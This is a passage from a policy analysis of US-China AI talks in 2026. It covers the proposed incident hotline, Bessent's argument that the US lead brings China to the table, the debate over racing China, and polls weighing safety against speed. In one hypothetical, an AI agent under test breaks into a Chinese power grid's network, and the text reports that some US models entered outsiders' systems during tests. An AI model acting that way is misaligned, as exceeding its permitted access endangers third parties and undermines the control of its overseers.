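### What the governments have not explained

#### Whether the November session took place

Both governments had promised another exchange by the end of November. Neither appears to have announced that it happened, who attended or what they discussed. Yonhap had understood the promise to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said would "advance" the dialogue. If Yonhap was right, the promised exchange consisted of a few sentences between Trump and Xi.

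The other possibilities are that officials met quietly or that they missed the date. A quiet meeting is plausible, since governments often keep technical talks private. But Bessent was promoting the results of Shenzhen on 20 November, and a working session on testing models would have been an obvious thing to mention. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, had described the November event as "an AI-specific dialogue", which doesn't fit a summit that also covered Taiwan, fentanyl and Iran very well.

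#### Who would answer the call

Neither government has named the office that would staff the incident channel. Bessent and He Lifeng, who run the trade talks, have been in charge so far. Some Americans blamed the failure in Geneva on Beijing sending diplomats instead of technical experts. By that standard the new arrangement is hardly better, because neither a treasury secretary nor a vice premier for the economy can judge whether a model has gone out of control. Each would have to rely on someone else, presumably in the intelligence services or an office such as the former AI Safety Institute.

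Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which the delegates in Geneva lacked. But putting them in charge makes the talks on AI risk depend on the trade relationship. The two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, Beijing could suspend the AI talks along with the others, or offer to resume them in exchange for better chips. China's foreign ministry has spoken for the dialogue too, so Beijing may not have decided which ministry is responsible for it.

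#### What would trigger an alert

The White House fact sheet did not define an "incident." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which events would be serious enough to count or what each side would tell the other. Berkowitz adds that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone." As that comparison suggests, the channel's most useful purpose is to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

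Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and a mistake in the test setup leads the agent to break into a Chinese power company's network. Several American companies' models did get into outsiders' systems during tests in 2026. Chinese engineers would see a skilled intrusion from American servers. Without a warning, Beijing might conclude that the US government was preparing to cut off China's electricity, and might retaliate. A prompt call would offer another explanation and perhaps technical details to help the engineers shut the agent out.

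The call can help only if several things happen first. The company has to notice what its agent has done and tell the government quickly, although it faces no stated penalty for keeping quiet. Officials then have to decide that the event is serious enough, admit it to a rival, and reveal something about what an American model can do. The Chinese then have to believe them, even though a government that really was attacking would also have an incentive to call and say it was an accident.

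Advance warning is even harder with open-weight models. If criminals used a downloaded Chinese model to attack American banks, its developer would probably learn about it from the news, so Beijing could not warn Washington beforehand. The American proposal to limit alerts to national security threats might exclude smaller attacks of this sort. That would keep routine crime from filling up the channel, but it would also give the two sides little practice before a crisis.

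### Can America talk because it leads?

In May, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China, and that this lead was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails. He did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead.

This theory of bargaining is reasonable. A government whose companies are behind has a reason to negotiate, because it has more to fear from the leader's models and more to learn from the leader's tests. The leader can also share a few safety practices without losing its position. The gap of about eight months that CAISI measured in May 2026 could therefore explain China's interest in talks.

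The US lead can't by itself explain why talks began in 2026, because the United States also led in 2024, when the Geneva talks produced nothing, and in October 2025, when the White House had nothing to report on AI from Busan. By May, however, Mythos had arrived, and Bessent's department was responsible for helping banks cope with it. This suggests that the new danger was at least as important in bringing Washington into talks as the US lead was in bringing Beijing.

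China's interest in AI diplomacy is also older than Bessent's theory implies. Beijing signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025 and has repeatedly asked for a role for the UN. It wanted some kind of AI diplomacy whether or not American models frightened it, partly because international rules might constrain the country leading in AI. The American government showed little interest in discussing guardrails for most of 2025.

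No one can check whether China would talk if it were ahead, since it never has been. Bessent's argument is also awkward for the policy it was meant to support. If the US lead makes the talks possible, selling China chips that help narrow that lead puts the talks at risk. On the day of Bessent's interview, Lawder reported, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Bessent said he knew nothing about it and that the Commerce Department made such decisions.

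The argument does work well politically, because it lets an official who wants to manage risk with China tell a president who wants to win that the talks are a result of winning. If Trump accepted it, the dialogue fit the dominance framing. But it also makes the talks vulnerable, because the same reasoning implies that they should end once the United States loses its lead, which is when Americans would have the most to fear from Chinese models.

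### How analysts judged the talks

Some analysts thought the new AI dialogue was the most important result of the September summit and would outlast the extension of the tariff truce, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, valued the summit's working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms in general. He told the Associated Press that they suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", so that it would depend less on the two presidents getting along. The best case for the channel is that a line officials have tested is useful in a crisis even if their presidents have stopped speaking.

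So far, though, the personal side of the dialogue has been more visible than the institutional side. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" their countries would never have a problem. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the two men holding hands and briefly hugging while their governments quarrelled over chips. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides might prefer to begin with a relatively easy issue, such as farm trade, to build trust. AI and chip controls were among the contentious issues. If he is right, AI talks will move slowly while easier deals remain to be made.

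The Associated Press also found no major breakthroughs in September. That is fair, but breakthroughs may be the wrong standard for a warning system, whose value lies in a call that nobody expects to make. A better test is whether the two governments have taken the routine steps that would make the call work, such as naming duty officers, agreeing on definitions and running a drill. By early December, they had announced none of these steps.

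Kratsios, a member of the administration, has been the most prominent advocate of the view that talks will backfire. He worries that dialogue with one country will lead to rules for everybody, and Wang Yi's remarks in October show that Beijing would like that. CSIS's account of why China favours global governance provides a strategic reason for the same fear. The danger seems manageable, though, because the United States can exchange warnings about accidents and still refuse to sign a treaty, as it has done so far.

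The talks are more likely to go wrong through the trade agenda. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". When Chinese diplomats complain about being guarded against, their complaints usually include the chip controls. Trump's officials have already loosened one of those controls in a trade deal, and their AI talks are now part of the trade negotiations too. A future deal that exchanged advanced chips for Chinese cooperation on safety would be easy to present as progress on both trade and safety.

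### The G20 in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, when Trump hosts the G20 summit at his golf resort near Miami. The main unresolved issues are economic: tariff reductions on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and what happens when the truce expires in January. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

As host, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. Any further step on the dialogue or the incident channel would therefore probably come from the two presidents' meeting, and the other members would learn of it from two separate statements.

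## Arguments and surveys on the race with China

When Kratsios rejected global rules and Bessent insisted on keeping the American lead, both assumed that the United States is in a race with China that it must win. Officials usually treat this as obvious. Investors, AI companies and a few essayists have argued for it at more length, and critics have disputed nearly every step of their argument.

### The case for racing

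The argument has four premises:

1. AI will give the country that leads in it a decisive and lasting advantage.
2. China is trying to become that country.
3. Anything that slows American developers, including safety rules, hands China the lead.
4. The world would be safer with the United States ahead than with China ahead.

If all four are true, even a good safety rule is worth adopting only if its benefits outweigh the risk of losing the race. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson 2026), Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, drew this conclusion for military AI when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

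Advocates of the race differ on what winning means. Some want to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes this line as the essence of the view. David Sacks defines winning as the world running on American technology.

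Trump's advisers mostly leaned towards the market version of the race. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. This weakens their case for speed, because a country that loses customers can win them back with a better product, so market share hardly justifies serious safety risks. Reaching AGI first might justify them, but several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close.

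### Would the winner keep its advantage?

The AI Action Plan doesn't define a finish line for the race, and the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that there isn't one. Military technology has always spread to rivals able to build it, so they think a country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to cripple or subjugate its rival. In business, they expect customers to switch between AI models based on price and convenience, which makes it hard for the leader to lock in a market.

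The best reply to Arbel and Tokson is that AI may differ from earlier technologies because it can help to improve itself. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could close it. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, and rivals to start the same process soon afterwards. Most of their evidence comes from how technology has developed so far, so it gives reason to doubt that AI will be an exception but can't rule it out.

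Writing for OpenAI in *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) make the more modest claim that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations. That is easier to believe, but although it supports wanting a lead, which Arbel and Tokson also want, it doesn't support giving up safety rules to get one.

### What China is trying to win

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and Americans who believe in the race often cite that plan. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, replied in The Wire China in 2025 that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They found that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that its leaders cared more about using AI to move the economy away from low-cost exports.

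Later documents mostly support them. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, Beijing promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It also hasn't made any concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably need.

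The evidence that China isn't racing may be incomplete, because Beijing would be unlikely to disclose a secret programme in a five-year plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have also said they want to build AGI, whatever the government's priorities. And China's restraint may not be entirely voluntary. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power makes little sense for laboratories short of chips and money. If so, the restraint is partly a result of American export controls and could change if Chinese companies got more chips.

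The documents also contain no evidence that China isn't competing for users. Spreading AI through its own economy and giving away open-weight models are good ways to win the contest as Sacks defines it. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) denies that the two countries are converging on the same path to AI leadership. This is a strong objection to the AGI version of the argument but a much weaker one to the market version.

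### The cost of delay

Opponents of regulation rely most on the claim that delay helps China. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Vance has worried that if America paused, its people could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Arbel and Tokson answer that AI knowledge leaks, so racing ahead also helps competitors advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Companies also copy by distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million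 exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because they depend on factories and on skills that can't be downloaded. Computing power is closer to these examples than algorithms are. Chan, a China specialist, told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and AGI mattered.

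If Chan is right, the United States has some time to spare. By CAISI's measurements, the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind in mid-2026, so a rule that delayed each release by a few weeks would use up only part of the lead, while a year's delay would use up all of it. Whether a rule would threaten the lead therefore depends on how long it would take to comply with, and people who cite China as a reason not to regulate seldom give a figure.

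### Is an American win safer?

Bessent has written that the real threat to AI safety is letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Dario Amodei of Anthropic takes AI risk much more seriously than most of Trump's officials do, but he too has called for democracies to stay ahead. In 2024 he proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would build AI quickly, keep key chips from rivals, and offer AI's economic benefits to states that joined them. The fear of an authoritarian government with far better surveillance and weapons is reasonable, and critics of racing generally don't dismiss it.

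They object that an AI system that escaped human control would be dangerous wherever it was built. Arbel and Tokson think racing makes a loss of control more likely, because companies have less time for tests and commanders feel pressure to let machines decide. They use the phrase "a race toward a brick wall" for building superintelligence, in the older sense of the word, before anyone can make it safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the potential harm would make it foolish to ignore such warnings, even though experts disagree about the danger.

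An advocate of racing can reply that a careful leader could use its lead to work on safety, while a country that falls behind has no say in how careful the winner is. This is probably the best argument for wanting an American lead. But it works only if the United States is willing to slow down when its systems become dangerous, and Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment suggests it might not be.

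### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the rhetoric of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. The mechanism is known in international relations as a security dilemma. One country spends more on AI to protect itself, the other sees this as a threat and spends more too, and each takes the other's spending as further evidence that its fears were justified.

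*Are you really in a race?* describes two American precedents. Scientists urged Washington to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did, but the Nazis decided in 1942 against a full-scale bomb project. In the late 1950s the United States rushed to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which decided in 1958 not to build up its long-range missiles. Both races were largely illusory, but the people who urged them on did not know that, and it would have been dangerous to assume that Hitler would fail.

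The evidence that this is happening with AI is thin, but one person's account describes the kind of effect the theory predicts. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published the AI Action Plan. She heard a Chinese participant at a meeting there say that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

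The timing also offers some support, since Senator Ted Cruz was calling AI a race with China by the autumn of 2016, according to ArcaMax, before Beijing published its 2017 plan. However, the two governments agreed to a dialogue in September 2026 after a year and a half of talk about dominance, so American rhetoric may have made cooperation harder but did not make it impossible.

### Studies of the language

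No published study appears to have counted the language of official US texts on AI before and after January 2025. A few come close:

- *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compiles public statements by officials of both countries on dangers such as biological weapons and AI escaping human control. It could serve as a baseline, but it predates Trump's return.
- *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* finds that the notable early change under Trump was in framing, especially the avoidance of the word "safety", with much continuity in chip controls and standards. Its comparison of documents was complete before Trump revoked Biden's order, so this is a comment on early events and not a result of the comparison.
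- *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language supports power. It describes a turn "from safety to action" and cites Vance's Paris speech, but its main subject is AI executives.

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, finds that the narrative comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security. Critics in that literature also see commercial interests behind it. Consistent with this suspicion, Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan, far more than in the Plan itself, and found that OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal. Transformer has a potential conflict of interest, since its main funder has close links with Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

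The count is better evidence of how useful the argument was to OpenAI than of whether it is true.

### What Americans choose

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI when a poll mentions no downsides. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 to rate the importance of US leadership from 0 to 10, and 72% chose 6 or higher. RAND called this "a resounding yes" to the administration's view. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults called US leadership extremely or very important, and another 34% called it somewhat important. The two surveys roughly agree, and much of the gap between 72% and 43% comes from which answers are counted.

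Other polls made people choose. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, covers a Fox News poll, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about standards for companies. An older, undated poll by America's New Majority Project asked voters the same question before and after having them consider China becoming the world leader in AI. The table gives the result from after.

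| Poll | Sample | Choice | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | US adults, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Support or oppose independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% | 9% |
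| Balara (Fox News) | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | A careful approach, or "rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China" | about 80% | about 20% |
| America's New Majority Project | Voters, undated | Limits on AI development, or developing it as quickly as possible | 50% | 33% |

Support for speed grows as China becomes more prominent in the question. The samples and options differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but in the New Majority poll, support for the fastest development rose 14 points among the same respondents after they considered a Chinese lead. Gallup's wording favors rules over speed. It asked about keeping rules, which sounds less drastic than adding them, and combined AI safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking of their personal data.

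None of these questions explicitly mentioned that America might lose. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on one that did. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead to China, though the article gives no percentage. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from that September in which some 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. The results may differ simply because "stricter rules" sounds like a smaller sacrifice than "slow down".

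Wording affects poll results even when the questions don't mention China. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was highest when the only alternative to mandatory protections against bioweapons and loss of control was no regulation at all, which made the choice rather easy. A fairer test of the administration's language was a question about whether to focus on safety review or on AI opportunity, which is close to the contrast Vance drew in Paris. Respondents preferred safety review by 69% to 19%.

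Republicans and Democrats differ more about China than about safety. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted to keep the safety rules. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important. It also found that 36% of adults thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, the reverse of what CAISI's tests show. Most Americans therefore want to keep the safety rules even though many think China is ahead.

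The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 let people rate each goal separately. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important goal for the government, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Trump was still arguing that month that slowing down would help China, and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. That doesn't mean they rejected his argument about China, because many were also worried about their jobs.
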